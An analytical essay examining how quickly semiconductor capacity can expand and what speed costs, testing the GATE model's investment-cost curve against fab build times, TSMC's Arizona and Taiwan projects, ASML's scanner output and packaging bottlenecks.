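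Epoch AI is itself uncertain about the size of this effect, later using eight months per tenfold increase as its central figure and calling four months plausible. Investors may also learn enough from benchmarks to commit earlier. Chipmakers don't wait for each fab to succeed before starting another. TSMC began its third fab in Arizona before the second had made any chips for sale.

A steep cost curve crudely stops GATE's planner from buying many years' worth of compute in the first year. Even so, the model finds it optimal to invest $25 trillion in AI today, a result Epoch AI calls dubious in the same essay. Epoch AI also says that GATE doesn't represent these serial delays very explicitly. In GATE, money buys compute immediately. With a real delay, there would be nothing to buy yet with much of that $25 trillion.

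### Delays in economic models

Prescott and Kydland (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, fitted a model of the American economy to quarterly post-war data. A crucial feature of the model is that new productive capital takes more than one period to build. Christiano and Todd, in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, describe each project in the model as taking four quarters and using the same amount of resources in each, so a project started in January adds nothing to production until the following January. The delay itself adds no penalty for starting many projects at once, so this is essentially the delay industry with a one-year wait.

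Christiano and Todd changed the pattern so that a project uses few resources in its first quarter, when the firm is mostly planning. Their version matched American business cycles better, including the persistence of booms and slumps. They cite a 1960 study by Mayer in which projects took 22 months on average, with the first seven spent on planning. Firms in another study, which covered 25 projects, spent less than 5% of the total cost in the first three months.

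If planning is that cheap, a firm can shorten the wait at little cost. A chipmaker that buys land, draws up designs and applies for permits before it knows whether it will need a fab can start construction as soon as demand appears. By Mayer's averages, a firm that had finished planning would wait 15 months instead of 22. Two chipmakers with the same budget could therefore respond to a boom at very different speeds, depending on how much each had prepared.

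In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck model a limit on investment that falls between a fixed delay and a convex cost. Each project has a maximum rate of spending and construction, and it earns nothing until it is complete. If a fab costs $20 billion and the firm can spend at most $10 billion a year on it, construction takes at least two years. The firm can go more slowly, and may want to if demand looks doubtful, but it can't pay to go faster. The maximum applies to each project, so the industry can still expand faster by starting more of them.

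Meier (2020), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, Time to Build, and the Business Cycle*, found that build times are volatile, lengthen when supply chains are disrupted, and are longer in downturns than in booms. This matters for GATE because a supplier with too many orders can either raise its prices or let its queue grow. If the queue grows, scarcity lengthens build times, so a modeller would have some reason to treat long build times as a sign of adjustment costs. But queues caused by high demand should be longest in booms, the opposite of the economy-wide pattern Meier found. Chipmaking may differ, since its worst queues have come when demand for chips was high.

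Lucca's *Resuscitating Time-to-Build* (2007) provides the closest theoretical link between delays and adjustment costs. In its model, a firm invests in many projects that are worth more together than apart, and it doesn't know how long each will take. AI chips are a good example, because a logic fab is of little use without memory and packaging plants. To use invented numbers, suppose a chipmaker and its partners start one of each, and each unfinished plant independently has a 50% chance of being finished in any given year. After one year, any one plant has a 50% chance of being finished, but the chance that all three are finished is only 12.5%. After two years, the chances are 75% and 42%.

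A firm that starts many projects at once will own, for a while, many finished plants that depend on others still being built, so it does better to increase its investment gradually. Lucca shows that, to a first approximation, investment in his model behaves as if firms paid a cost for changing their investment from one period to the next.

This turns a delay into an adjustment cost, but it is of little use for GATE. The equivalent cost is the investment adjustment cost that Christiano and colleagues used, which disappears once investment is steady, whereas GATE's premium depends on the size of the stock. The equivalence also holds only for small changes, so it can't determine whether the exponent should be 2 or 4.

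### What halving the schedule costs

Curvature shows up in the premium for doing the same job in less time. Write C(x) for yearly spending in GATE's formula, as a multiple of the value of the existing stock, at an addition rate of x. To double the stock over T years, the world adds 1/T of it each year for T years, so the total cost is

T × C(1/T) = T × ((1 + a/T)^χ − 1) / (χa)

This calculation ignores wear and holds the stock in the formula at its starting size. The table gives the total cost as a multiple of what the new compute would cost if there were no hurry to build it. The middle column uses the quadratic curve that matches GATE's at low speeds.

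| Time to double the stock, T | χ = 2, a = 2 years | χ = 2, a = 6 years | χ = 4, a = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 1 year | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 6 months | 3 | 7 | 39 |

With GATE's defaults, cutting the build time T from four years to two raises the total cost by 85%, and cutting it from one year to six months nearly quadruples it. When a/T is large, yearly spending is roughly proportional to (1/T)^χ. Halving T then multiplies yearly spending by 2^χ but halves the number of years, so the total cost rises by a factor approaching 2^(χ − 1), which is 8 when χ is 4 and 2 when χ is 2.

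If the stock in the formula grows as the new chips arrive, the totals in the last column fall to about 1.7, 2.6, 5.8 and 19, but the limit of 8 stays the same.

Quadratic costs can be tested without knowing a. They imply that halving the schedule at most doubles the cost, so one reliable case in which it tripled the cost would rule them out. A smaller increase would be less conclusive, because even a steep curve is nearly flat at low speeds. Prices for the same job on three different schedules would be enough to estimate both parameters. If a job cost $100 million over four years, $185 million over two and $492 million over one, GATE's defaults would fit all three. A quadratic curve could match the first two only with a timescale of 44 years, and would then predict $354 million for the third.

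This derivation covers an expansion by the whole industry, while most real prices for speed are for single projects. A chipmaker that rushes one fab can hire crews away from other sites, which the world as a whole can't do. But with enough notice, the industry can grow quickly by starting more fabs at the normal pace, without paying the premium for rushing a single fab. A project's premium is therefore most informative about the first years of an unexpected boom.

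### Evidence on the price of speed

Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, called the general problem time compression diseconomies. A business student can't learn as much in one year as in two by working twice as hard. Likewise, a firm that spends on research at a steady rate gains more know-how than one that spends at twice the rate for half as long. The same money buys less when it is spent faster, as any χ above 1 implies.

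Their argument fits a fab's ramp-up particularly well. A trial wafer takes weeks to pass through the fab, and engineers use the results of one batch to plan the next. Running twice as many wafers at once gives them more data but doesn't get them the next batch's results any sooner. This is a good reason to expect costs to rise with speed, but it doesn't determine the exponent.

Construction managers estimate the cost of speed stage by stage. In an invented example, a $20 billion fab takes 24 months, and the manager can save three months on the building at $100 million a month, three on installing tools at $300 million a month, and one on qualification at $900 million. The manager buys the cheapest months first, so each further month costs at least as much as the one before, and the cost of speed is convex. Saving all seven months costs $2.1 billion, about a tenth of the price of the fab.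 No amount of money can shorten the schedule further, so a single project can behave like the premium industry down to 17 months and like the delay industry below that.

Epoch AI says there is little evidence on the trade-off between lead time and investment. It cites Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI completed in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. Under GATE's curve, Colossus would have cost 10 to 26 times as much as a project built at the usual pace.

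xAI is very unlikely to have paid anything like that. At $30,000 each, the site's first 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, and ten times that would be $30 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the hardware for the site's second phase cost nearly $10 billion. But xAI rushed the construction and wiring of one site, and the chips came from fabs that were already running. Colossus therefore shows that building can go faster than is typical, but it is weak evidence about how much the world would pay to make chips faster.

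By 2005, according to the Intel Technology Journal (2005), Intel was buying options that gave it the right to purchase a chipmaking tool with a shorter lead time at a price agreed in advance. *Optimizing Capital Investment Decisions at Intel Corporation* describes the programme as a response to suppliers' growing lead times and to demand that was getting harder to forecast. At the time of that paper, Intel was spending over $5 billion a year on manufacturing equipment.

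*Capacity Planning in the Semiconductor Industry* (Peng, Erhun and colleagues, 2012) describes how Intel could choose between a slower, cheaper way of buying tools and a faster, more expensive one. Intel first picks a lead time and price for each method from a menu its suppliers offer. It then reserves a number of tools under each method and places orders later, as its demand forecasts improve. The best ordering rule was so hard to find, even in the simplest case, that Peng and colleagues used an approximate one. They report savings of tens of millions of dollars for one generation of Intel's manufacturing process.

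Those savings measure the value of being able to decide late, which can stay high over a wide range of prices for speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Intel needs 100 tools for certain and has an even chance of needing 20 more, which would otherwise be worthless to it. A tool costs $50 million at the normal lead time. For a $2 million fee, the supplier will reserve a place for a tool, which Intel can then buy for another $54 million and receive in half the time. Ordering 120 tools at the normal pace costs $6 billion. Ordering 100 and buying options on the other 20 costs $5.58 billion on average, saving $420 million. If the fast price were $60 million, the saving would still be $360 million, although the premium for speed, including the option fee, would have risen from 12% to 24%.

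The contracts show that tool makers sell speed, at least to large customers, so lead times for tools aren't fixed in the way the delay industry assumes. Intel's use of the slower mode also implies that the faster one carried a real premium. A supplier's menu of lead times and prices would be the most direct evidence of curvature. But a tool maker can often deliver early to one customer by making another wait. Intel would then be paying for a place in the queue, and that price may have little to do with the cost of building more tools in a year. A year in which every chipmaker wanted the fast option at once would provide better evidence.

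## How long a fab takes to build

GATE's timescale uses a build time from VerWey, who found that new fabs took an average of 682 days, or nearly 1.9 years, from the start of construction to the start of production. How well this average predicts the length of an expansion depends on what happens before construction and after production starts, and on whether the builders were in a hurry.

### VerWey's 635 fabs

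VerWey took the dates from SEMI's World Fab Forecast, a database of fab projects. The sample contains about 635 greenfield fabs, which are new plants rather than extensions of old ones. Construction of each fab began in 1990 or later, and production began by 1 December 2020.

In VerWey's figures, Japan was the fastest region, with an average of 584 days. South Korea averaged 620, Taiwan 654, Europe and the Middle East 690, China 701, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781. The Americas figure covers the whole region, though most of its fabs are in the United States.

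| | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55 fabs, 665 days | 43 fabs, about 730 days | 22 fabs, 918 days |
| China | 14 fabs, about 630 days | 75 fabs, 747 days | 95 fabs, 675 days |
| Taiwan | 27 fabs, 610 days | 30 fabs, 703 days | 27 fabs, 642 days |

The two values marked "about" are derived from the regional averages, assuming that nearly all fabs in the Americas were in the United States. Taiwan's figures for the three decades, weighted by the number of fabs, give exactly 654 days. The only inconsistency is in the number of very large fabs, which can start at least 100,000 wafers a month. VerWey's text gives 24 of them outside China, but the chart's regional counts add up to 22. These fabs took about 668 days on average, so size doesn't seem to have slowed construction.

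American fabs took 38% longer to build, on average, in the 2010s than in the 1990s. But the 2010s average covers only 22 fabs, so a few slow projects could have raised it substantially. If 18 of them had taken 730 days, as was typical in the 2000s, four fabs that each took nearly five years would account for the whole increase.

VerWey blames permits for part of the slowdown, but most of the wait for permits comes before construction and so falls outside the 918 days. Permits can still cause delays later, because a chipmaker keeps changing its tools and processes while it sets up a fab. Intel's flexible air permit for its fab in Aloha, Oregon, approved 150 to 200 such changes in advance and saved the company hundreds of business days. The figures fit at least as well with the idea that American builders lost practice as they built fewer fabs.

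### What the 682 days leave out

Build time here runs until production begins, so it excludes the ramp-up. C.C. Wei estimates that building and ramping up a fab together take three to five years. Developing a new process such as A14, building capacity for it and ramping it up takes longer, five to seven years by Wei's estimate in *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Much of that time goes to research, which a firm can skip if it is only adding capacity for an existing process.

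The cut-off date also biases the sample towards quick projects. A fab started on 1 January 2019 counts only if it was producing within 700 days. One that took 918 days, the American average for the decade, isn't in the data, and neither are abandoned projects. The true averages for the 2010s were therefore probably longer than the published ones, and the bias is likely to be worst where firms started many fabs late in the decade. China's apparent improvement from 747 to 675 days is somewhat suspect for this reason.

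VerWey's exclusion of extensions to existing fabs has the opposite effect, because extensions usually take less time and firms such as Samsung and TSMC often prefer them. The sample also mixes three decades of memory and logic plants of every size, so many of its fabs were much simpler than the ones that make AI chips.

The data also don't record how urgently the owner wanted the fab finished. A chipmaker that starts building just before a slump may leave the fab half-finished for a year, which appears in the database as a long build time. An average over booms and slumps therefore measures how long firms chose to take, and the shortest possible time could be much shorter.

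### Permits and other work before construction

In the United States, state and local governments grant most environmental permits. According to CSIS, the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues fewer than 5% of them. Local politics can also hold up a fab, as when two town boards had to change their zoning rules before GlobalFoundries could develop its site in Malta, New York.

Federal money can add another layer of review. CSIS warned in 2022 that fabs subsidised under the CHIPS Act, the American law that funds chip factories, would fall under the National Environmental Policy Act, whose full environmental impact statements took 4.5 years on average. Adding that delay would more than triple VerWey's average build time. TSMC, the best-known recipient, had no such delay. It began building in Arizona in 2021, before the CHIPS Act existed. The government finalised its grant in November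 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), by which time the first fab was entering volume production.

Negotiating public support can also take time. TSMC has told officials in Texas that a property tax abatement would be a deciding factor in whether it builds a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026).

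A firm that builds one fab after another can do much of this work in parallel. TSMC applied for its fourth Arizona permit while it was still building the third fab, and by January 2026 it had bought a second large plot nearby, as Wei explained in TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). In July it announced several more Arizona fabs, and in December it broke ground on the fifth phase of the site. Permits that might take a newcomer a year or more need not slow a steady builder much, as long as it keeps applying for them before it needs them.

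### Why Exyte's figures differ

Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which builds fabs, gives a starker comparison than VerWey. Semiconductor Digest reports his estimate that a fab takes 38 months to build in the United States and 34 in Europe, whereas one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. He concludes that building in the West takes twice as long and costs twice as much.

The 38-month and 20-month figures start at different points. Blaschitz counts the American 38 months from permitting and design until the fab can start making wafers, while the 20 months cover the construction of one facility, apparently without the planning. VerWey's averages for the 2010s, which count from the start of construction in both countries, are about 30 months for the United States and 21 for Taiwan. On that basis, American fabs took about 1.4 times as long.

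The eight months between VerWey's 30 months and Exyte's 38 would be permits and design. But permits alone can take 12 to 18 months for a large American fab, so the two sources agree only roughly.

Blaschitz says experience is one of the main reasons Taiwan builds fabs quickly. Taiwanese builders put them up all the time, and he says their drawings leave out half the detail a Western crew would need. Their suppliers are also very good.

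Round-the-clock work is another likely reason. Exyte estimates that building a large fab takes 30 to 40 million hours of work. Suppose it takes 35 million, each worker does 175 hours a month, and the site has room for about 6,700 people at a time. (The last two numbers are invented.) With a day shift alone, construction takes 30 months. Adding a night shift half that size brings the workforce to about 10,000 and shortens construction to 20 months. Crews at TSMC's site in Kumamoto, Japan, reportedly worked day and night and finished the main building in about 20 months.

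If an hour of labor costs $50 by day and $75 by night, the night shift in this example adds about $290 million, or 1.5% of the price of a $20 billion fab. That is a small premium for saving ten months. It would be much larger if every site in a region added a night shift at once, because builders would have to bring in workers from elsewhere.

Blaschitz says that construction costs twice as much in the West but process equipment costs about the same, so the whole fab costs less than twice as much. If the building costs $5 billion in Taiwan and the tools cost $15 billion, the fab costs $20 billion there and $25 billion in the United States, or 25% more.

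### Projects with known dates

The table gives the main dates for fabs that firms have recently started or announced, to show how long each stage takes. A dash marks a date that is still open or unconfirmed.

| Project | Building began | Tools arrived | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | 2021 | late 2022 | fourth quarter of 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | late 2022 | second half of 2026 | third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
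| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | by January 2026 | – | by the end of the decade (planned) |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 1 | 2022 | late 2023 | late 2024 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | by January 2026 | – | 2028 (planned) |
| TSMC Tainan, 3 nm fab announced in April 2026 | – | – | first half of 2027 (planned) |
| TSMC Tainan, 3 nm fab announced in October 2026 | – | – | first half of 2028 (planned) |
| Intel Ohio, fab 1 | September 2022 | – | 2030 or 2031 (planned; originally 2025) |
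| Musk's Terafab | – | – | second half of 2028 (planned) |

Arizona's fab 1 took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. Kumamoto's fab 1 took more than two and a half years, compared with VerWey's average of 1.6 years for Japan. Volume production comes later than the first production that SEMI's database presumably records, so the difference in definitions explains some of the gap. To estimate when a new fab will supply chips in quantity, a modeller should add a year or more to VerWey's averages.

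TSMC's fab 2 in Arizona will have taken more than four and a half years if it meets its current target, longer than fab 1. Most of the extra time was spent waiting. TSMC had finished the building by January 2026 but planned to start installing tools only in October, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), which cites Taiwan's Commercial Times. The last stage, from tools to volume production, should take about a year, compared with roughly two for fab 1.

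Fab 3 will use TSMC's newest processes, N2 and A16. Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026) reports that the company aims to reach volume production there by the end of the decade, about four or five years after construction began. All the Arizona build times are much longer than Hartware's general figures for TSMC's overseas projects, which are about six quarters in the past and four or five quarters now. Hartware's figures must cover only part of the job, probably the building itself.

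Intel's Ohio project shows how long a fab can take when its owner is no longer in a hurry. Intel broke ground in September 2022 and planned to start production in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the start to 2030 or 2031, saying it was matching the timing to its business needs and to demand. CSIS cites estimates that delay can add 5% a year to the cost of a large project. On the $20 billion that Intel planned to spend, that would be about $1 billion a year, or $5 billion over five years. Intel presumably expected to lose more by opening a fab without enough customers.

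Elon Musk's Terafab, a chip complex he is developing with Tesla and SpaceX, has the most ambitious schedule. Observer reports that Musk wants a test chip in May or June 2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, and that he admits the dates are very uncertain. TSMC's first Arizona fab took longer than this schedule allows, even though it used a process the company already ran in Taiwan.

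Wei told analysts in July that a customer who switches to a new chipmaker needs about five years to learn the technology, make test chips and ramp up. TSMC's own record mostly supports him, though he has an obvious interest in discouraging rivals. The Korea Times reports that TSMC could sublease part of the complex. Having an experienced operator there would make the schedule more believable, but neither side had announced a deal by late October.

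### Whether urgency has shortened any project

When TSMC started building its second Arizona fab in late 2022, it planned to begin production in 2026, but it later delayed this to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because, as Focus Taiwan reported, American customers had urged it to go faster. By October the target was the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of the previous plan, according to UDN's *魏哲家：台積電亞利桑那州第二座晶圓廠 2027年第3季量產進度優預期*. The faster schedule has so far recovered about one year of the two-year delay, so the project is ahead of the 2028 date but still behind the original plan.

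The case provides little evidence about the cost of building faster. Hartware attributes TSMC's faster work abroad to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management, and adds that the company is hiring specialists in cleanroom electrical and mechanical systems. Wei told analysts in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had learned a lot in Arizona and expected its costs there to improve. If the same experience makes a project both faster and cheaper, comparing fab 1 with fab 2 would make speed itself appear to save money.

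TSMC's accounts don't show the cost of haste separately either. The company expects its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 later, but those figures cover everything that makes a young foreign fab expensive.

TSMC seems to have saved more time by preparing than by rushing. In April 2026 it announced a new 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, with volume production in the first half of 2027. That leaves 8 to 15 months, far less than Wei's estimate of two to three years, so work on the site had almost certainly begun well before the announcement. Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up* reported a second new Tainan fab in October, with 14 to 21 months until volume production. Both fabs join an existing cluster, where land, utilities and trained staff are close by. Counting from the announcement would suggest that TSMC can build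 a fab in about a year, which probably understates the build time.

TSMC also adds capacity without new construction. It is converting 5-nanometre tools in Taiwan to make 3-nanometre chips and moving work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. It plans to wind down two old fabs that use smaller wafers and use the space for advanced production. Such measures are part of how a chipmaker can respond to a boom within months. They are limited, because every converted line takes capacity away from an older process that may still have customers.

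Some of the wait for new chips comes from TSMC's caution about demand rather than a lack of money, and neither a construction time nor a price for overtime would capture it. In July 2026 Wei told analysts that he believed each customer's forecast, but that their total couldn't be right. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate. According to 张, it has sent teams to the United States to check cloud companies' progress on data centres and power supplies. Asked when TSMC would spend the additional $100 billion for Arizona, Wei said the schedule depended mostly on the market and customers' needs, although TSMC was speeding it up as much as possible.

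### Building nearly 20 at once

TSMC's construction programme is the largest test so far of whether many simultaneous projects slow one another down. In October 2026 Wei counted nearly 20 facilities in progress, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* compares this with the four or five new buildings the company typically had under construction in the past.

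The comparison exaggerates the jump. The larger number includes packaging plants and fabs that TSMC is already equipping, and it plans to build the 13 Taiwanese facilities over several years. TSMC's capital spending, which was $29.8 billion in 2024, will only about double by 2026. Still, the programme is big for the industry. In VerWey's sample, firms worldwide started about 20 fabs a year. If each took 1.9 years, about 38 were under construction at any time. TSMC alone now has about half that many facilities in progress.

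TSMC has reported no delays so far. In October Wei said that the first new Tainan fab was on schedule, Arizona's fab 2 was slightly early and Kumamoto's fab 2 was going to plan. TSMC is reporting on its own projects, though, and it started most of these fabs before the programme reached its present size. The newest projects haven't yet reached the stage where they would compete for the same specialists.

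The number of construction workers gives a rough idea of when crowding might begin. The White House estimates, according to IBTimes UK, that the Arizona expansion supports more than 12,000 construction jobs. Working 2,000 hours a year each, 12,000 people would supply 24 million hours annually, enough to build about two fabs of Exyte's size every three years. TSMC plans ten fabs in Arizona, and this workforce would take about twelve years to build the eight after fab 2. To finish them in six, TSMC would need either twice as many workers, in a region where other builders also want them, or builders who work much faster than Exyte's figures imply.

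Construction times have not moved consistently with the number of fabs being built. Chinese builders put up 14 fabs in the 1990s, 75 in the 2000s and 95 in the 2010s. They were slower in the 2000s than in the 1990s, then became faster in the 2010s. A sudden increase in building may stretch crews at first and train them later, which would fit both changes, but decade averages are too coarse to separate this from changes in the kind of fab. American builders had fewer projects in each decade and took longer over each one, so a small workload doesn't guarantee speed.

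The fabs that reach tool installation in 2027 and 2028 will provide better evidence, because by then TSMC will be fitting out several sites at once. If those fabs take much longer to go from tool installation to volume production than the year expected for Arizona's fab 2, crowding will be a likely cause. The delay could also come from tool suppliers that can't keep up.

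## Bottlenecks in wafers, lithography machines, packaging and memory

Since 2023, logic wafers, the scanners that print them, packaging and memory have all been scarce at some point, and their suppliers have expanded at very different speeds. Each expansion gives modellers some idea of how fast output grew and what happened to the price, which data from decades of slow growth can't provide. However, the price can be far from what the extra output cost to produce.

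### Advanced logic wafers

Leading AI chips are made with what the industry calls processes of 7 nanometres and below. SEMI (2025) put the world's capacity for these processes at 850,000 wafers a month in 2024. It forecast growth of 15% in 2025 and 18% in 2026, then about 10% a year to reach 1.4 million wafers a month in 2028.

That forecast dates from June 2025, and the slowdown after 2026 now looks doubtful. In April 2026, SEMI (2026) expected chipmakers to spend $133 billion on equipment for 300 mm fabs that year and $172 billion in 2029. By October, SEMI had raised these forecasts to $149 billion and $227 billion, increases of 12% and 32%, according to Evertiq's *300mm fab equipment spending set to reach $227 billion by 2029* (2026). Chipmakers can evidently get some extra machines at short notice, but they can change their plans much more with three years' notice.

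The number of new fabs also points to faster growth from 2027. According to SMM's *SEMI*, a summary of the October forecast, 13 new 300 mm fabs or lines will begin operating in 2026 and 23 in 2027. Construction spending will rise by a third in 2027, to $63.3 billion, although chipmakers will start slightly fewer projects than in 2026. Some of that money will pay for projects that started earlier, so the increase doesn't mean that each fab will cost a third more.

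TSMC's capital spending was flat during the first two years of the AI boom, at $30.4 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024. It rose to about $40 billion in 2025, and the budget for 2026 is $60–64 billion. If a fab takes two to three years to build, as Wei told analysts, many of the wafers on sale in 2026 come from fabs that TSMC decided to build while its spending was flat.

At the end of 2025, TSMC estimated how many machines it would have to buy to meet customers' demand in 2026. Cliff Hou, its deputy co-chief operating officer, said at the Semicon Taiwan trade fair in September 2026 that the number had grown to 1.5 times that estimate within a quarter and to 1.9 times by July, according to UDN's *SEMICON／侯永清：AI需求劇增30年首見 台積電所需採購設備超預期* (2026). Citing Bloomberg and Taiwanese media, 박 (2026), in *TSMC "AI 수요 30년간 처음"…반도체 장비 수요 1.9배로*, also gives 1.9 but puts the first-quarter figure at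 1.25.

TSMC's budget grew far less than its estimated demand for equipment. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* (2026) finds that the midpoint of the budget rose by only about 15% between January and July, from $54 billion to $62 billion. Part of the gap may arise because the budget also pays for buildings, the additional machines could be cheaper types, and TSMC will presumably pay for some of them after 2026. But the simplest explanation is that Hou was counting the machines TSMC would need, whether or not it could get them. In that case, Hou's 1.9 figure measures demand, and the 15% is closer to a measure of what suppliers could deliver.

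Several shortages limit further expansion. In June 2026, Wei told journalists that machines for making advanced chips were scarce and that their makers blamed a lack of components, Wang reported. 박 adds that TSMC has trouble finding skilled construction workers. Neither report gives a price for earlier delivery of the machines.

### TSMC's margins and its queue

TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 54.4% in 2023, 56.1% in 2024 and 59.9% in 2025. Observer reports 66.4% for the third quarter of 2026. The increase from 59.9% to 66.4% means that TSMC went from charging 2.5 times its production costs to almost 3 times, a rise of about 19% in its prices relative to its costs.

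Not all of that comes from higher prices. When a fab runs full, the cost of its machines is spread over more wafers, so the margin rises even if the price doesn't change. The start of 2-nanometre production, however, caused most of the margin's 1.3-percentage-point fall between the second and third quarters.

Revenue provides a second, equally rough check. TSMC expects its dollar revenue to grow by 44% in 2026. If its wafer output grew by 18%, in line with SEMI's forecast for global advanced capacity, revenue per wafer rose by 22%. That increase includes the move to more expensive generations of chip, extra packaging work and fuller use of existing lines. Both calculations suggest that the price of the same wafer rose by less than 20% in 2026, and perhaps by much less. An analyst asked Wei in October whether reported price increases would apply to existing commitments, and he did not answer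 directly.

A price rise of that size hasn't cleared the market. At the groundbreaking for TSMC's fifth Arizona fab, Wei joked to his customers that "I don't have any more wafers to share with you", according to Mint. A few minutes later Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, asked him for more from the same stage. If TSMC charged whatever its customers would pay, those who couldn't get wafers could outbid others, and there would be no queue.

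TSMC makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Mint, so it could probably charge more for a year or two. It hasn't explained why it doesn't, but the likely reason is that customers choose a manufacturer years before they need the wafers. A chip designer who felt exploited in 2026 would have a good reason to help Samsung or Intel become a serious alternative by 2030.

### EUV scanners

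ASML's sales of EUV scanners fell from 53 in 2023 to 44 in 2024, just as the AI boom began. In 2025 it shipped 44 of the standard type, known as low-NA, and it plans to ship about 65 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That would be 48% more than in 2025 but only 23% more than the 2023 total. Part of the planned increase is therefore a return to earlier output, which is easier than reaching a new level.

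ASML (2026) plans to raise its capacity by another 30% in 2027, to about 85 scanners, and in July was investigating a further 30% for 2028, which would take it to about 110. Its managers said on a call with analysts, transcribed in Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), that they could reach both figures by using their existing cleanrooms better. ASML can therefore expand output to two and a half times the 2025 level without new cleanrooms if its suppliers keep up.

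Counting scanners also understates the growth in lithography capacity. The models ASML will ship in 2027 process more wafers per hour than the mix it shipped in 2026, so 30% more machines will add about 45% more capacity. Chipmakers can also buy upgrades for scanners they already own. ASML's sales of services and upgrades reached €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, two-thirds more than a year earlier. Upgrades are one of the quickest ways to add capacity because they need no extra cleanroom space or new machines, but each scanner can take only a limited number.

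The price of a scanner seems to have stayed about the same during the jump in 2026. ASML expects its revenue from EUV scanners to rise by more than 45% and the number of low-NA machines to rise by 48%. The comparison isn't exact, because the revenue includes a few newer High-NA machines. In 2025, by contrast, EUV revenue grew by 39%, and ASML's chief financial officer attributed much of that to higher prices per machine, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. But most of the machines sold that year could print 220 wafers an hour instead of 160, so buyers paid more for a faster machine.

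ASML's costs didn't climb relative to its sales either. Its cost of sales will rise by about 28% in 2026 while its sales rise by about 36%, based on its results for the first three quarters and its guidance for the fourth. The chief financial officer gave several reasons for the better margin, including better-priced EUV models, a strong upgrade business and a larger volume over which to spread fixed costs. If building 48% more scanners had required a lot of overtime and emergency purchases, these figures would probably show some trace of it.

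ASML's prices will begin to rise during 2027, but the full increase will show only in 2028 or later, because machines already ordered generally keep their old prices. ASML sets prices according to a machine's value to its buyer, and in July its chief financial officer agreed that the shortage gave it more freedom to raise them. By October it had finished negotiating with its main customers. Annual data would show quantities growing fast at a flat price in 2026, and might show slower growth at a higher price in 2028.

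ASML couldn't quickly increase its output of immersion scanners, an older kind of machine that chipmakers use for less demanding layers, because its optics supplier, ZEISS, hadn't had enough notice. In 2025 ASML told ZEISS to prepare for far fewer of these scanners than customers turned out to want. Output was therefore low in the first half of 2026, and more money couldn't have raised it because ZEISS hadn't started making the extra lenses. ASML expected to make up the difference in the second half, but the year's total, around 130, will only match that of 2025.

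ASML now has more advance notice of demand than usual. It ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of orders in hand, more than its sales for that year, according to ASML. By July 2026 it had nearly filled its low-NA capacity for 2027 and held a significant number of orders for 2028, and customers had begun to ask about 2029 and 2030. These orders suggest a wait of two years or more, but the wait is mostly time spent in the queue, so it is a poor guide to how long ASML takes to build a scanner.

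In July the managers said 85 scanners balanced what customers wanted in 2027 against what the supply chain could do. Three months later they expected output to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 and were looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase.

A rough calculation suggests that there are just enough scanners for the forecast growth in logic capacity. Assuming that a scanner rated at 230 wafers an hour averages 70% of that rate over a month, and that each advanced wafer passes through it 20 times, one scanner supports about 5,800 wafers of monthly capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, 54% of ASML's equipment revenue came from logic chipmakers. If they also received 54% of the 65 scanners, they could add about 200,000 wafers a month, slightly more than the 178,000 that SEMI forecast for 2026.

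On the same assumptions, the 85 scanners of 2027 would support a further 270,000 wafers a month, an increase of about 23%. The supply of scanners is therefore tight, but it doesn't limit the growth of advanced capacity to the 10% a year in SEMI's older forecast. Growth could well be lower than 23%, because newer processes may need more passes per wafer and memory makers may take more than their current share of scanners.

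### Advanced packaging

CoWoS, the process that joins the logic die to its memory, was the first widely recognised bottleneck of the AI boom, and its capacity has grown the fastest. TSMC told investors that it aimed to roughly double its CoWoS capacity in 2024 and to double it again in 2025. If it met both targets, capacity at the end of 2025 was about four times that at the end of 2023. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity in wafers. Focus Taiwan reported that in October 2026 TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, told investors only that the company would ensure enough capacity to meet demand.

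Packaging is easier to expand than a logic fab because it needs no EUV scanners, as the wiring that connects the dies is much coarser than the circuits on them. It is also a small business, so a customer who doubles its orders strains few suppliers. SEMI (2026) forecast in July that worldwide sales of assembly and packaging equipment would total $6.7 billion that year, 4% of the $165.9 billion that chipmakers and packaging firms would spend on all equipment.

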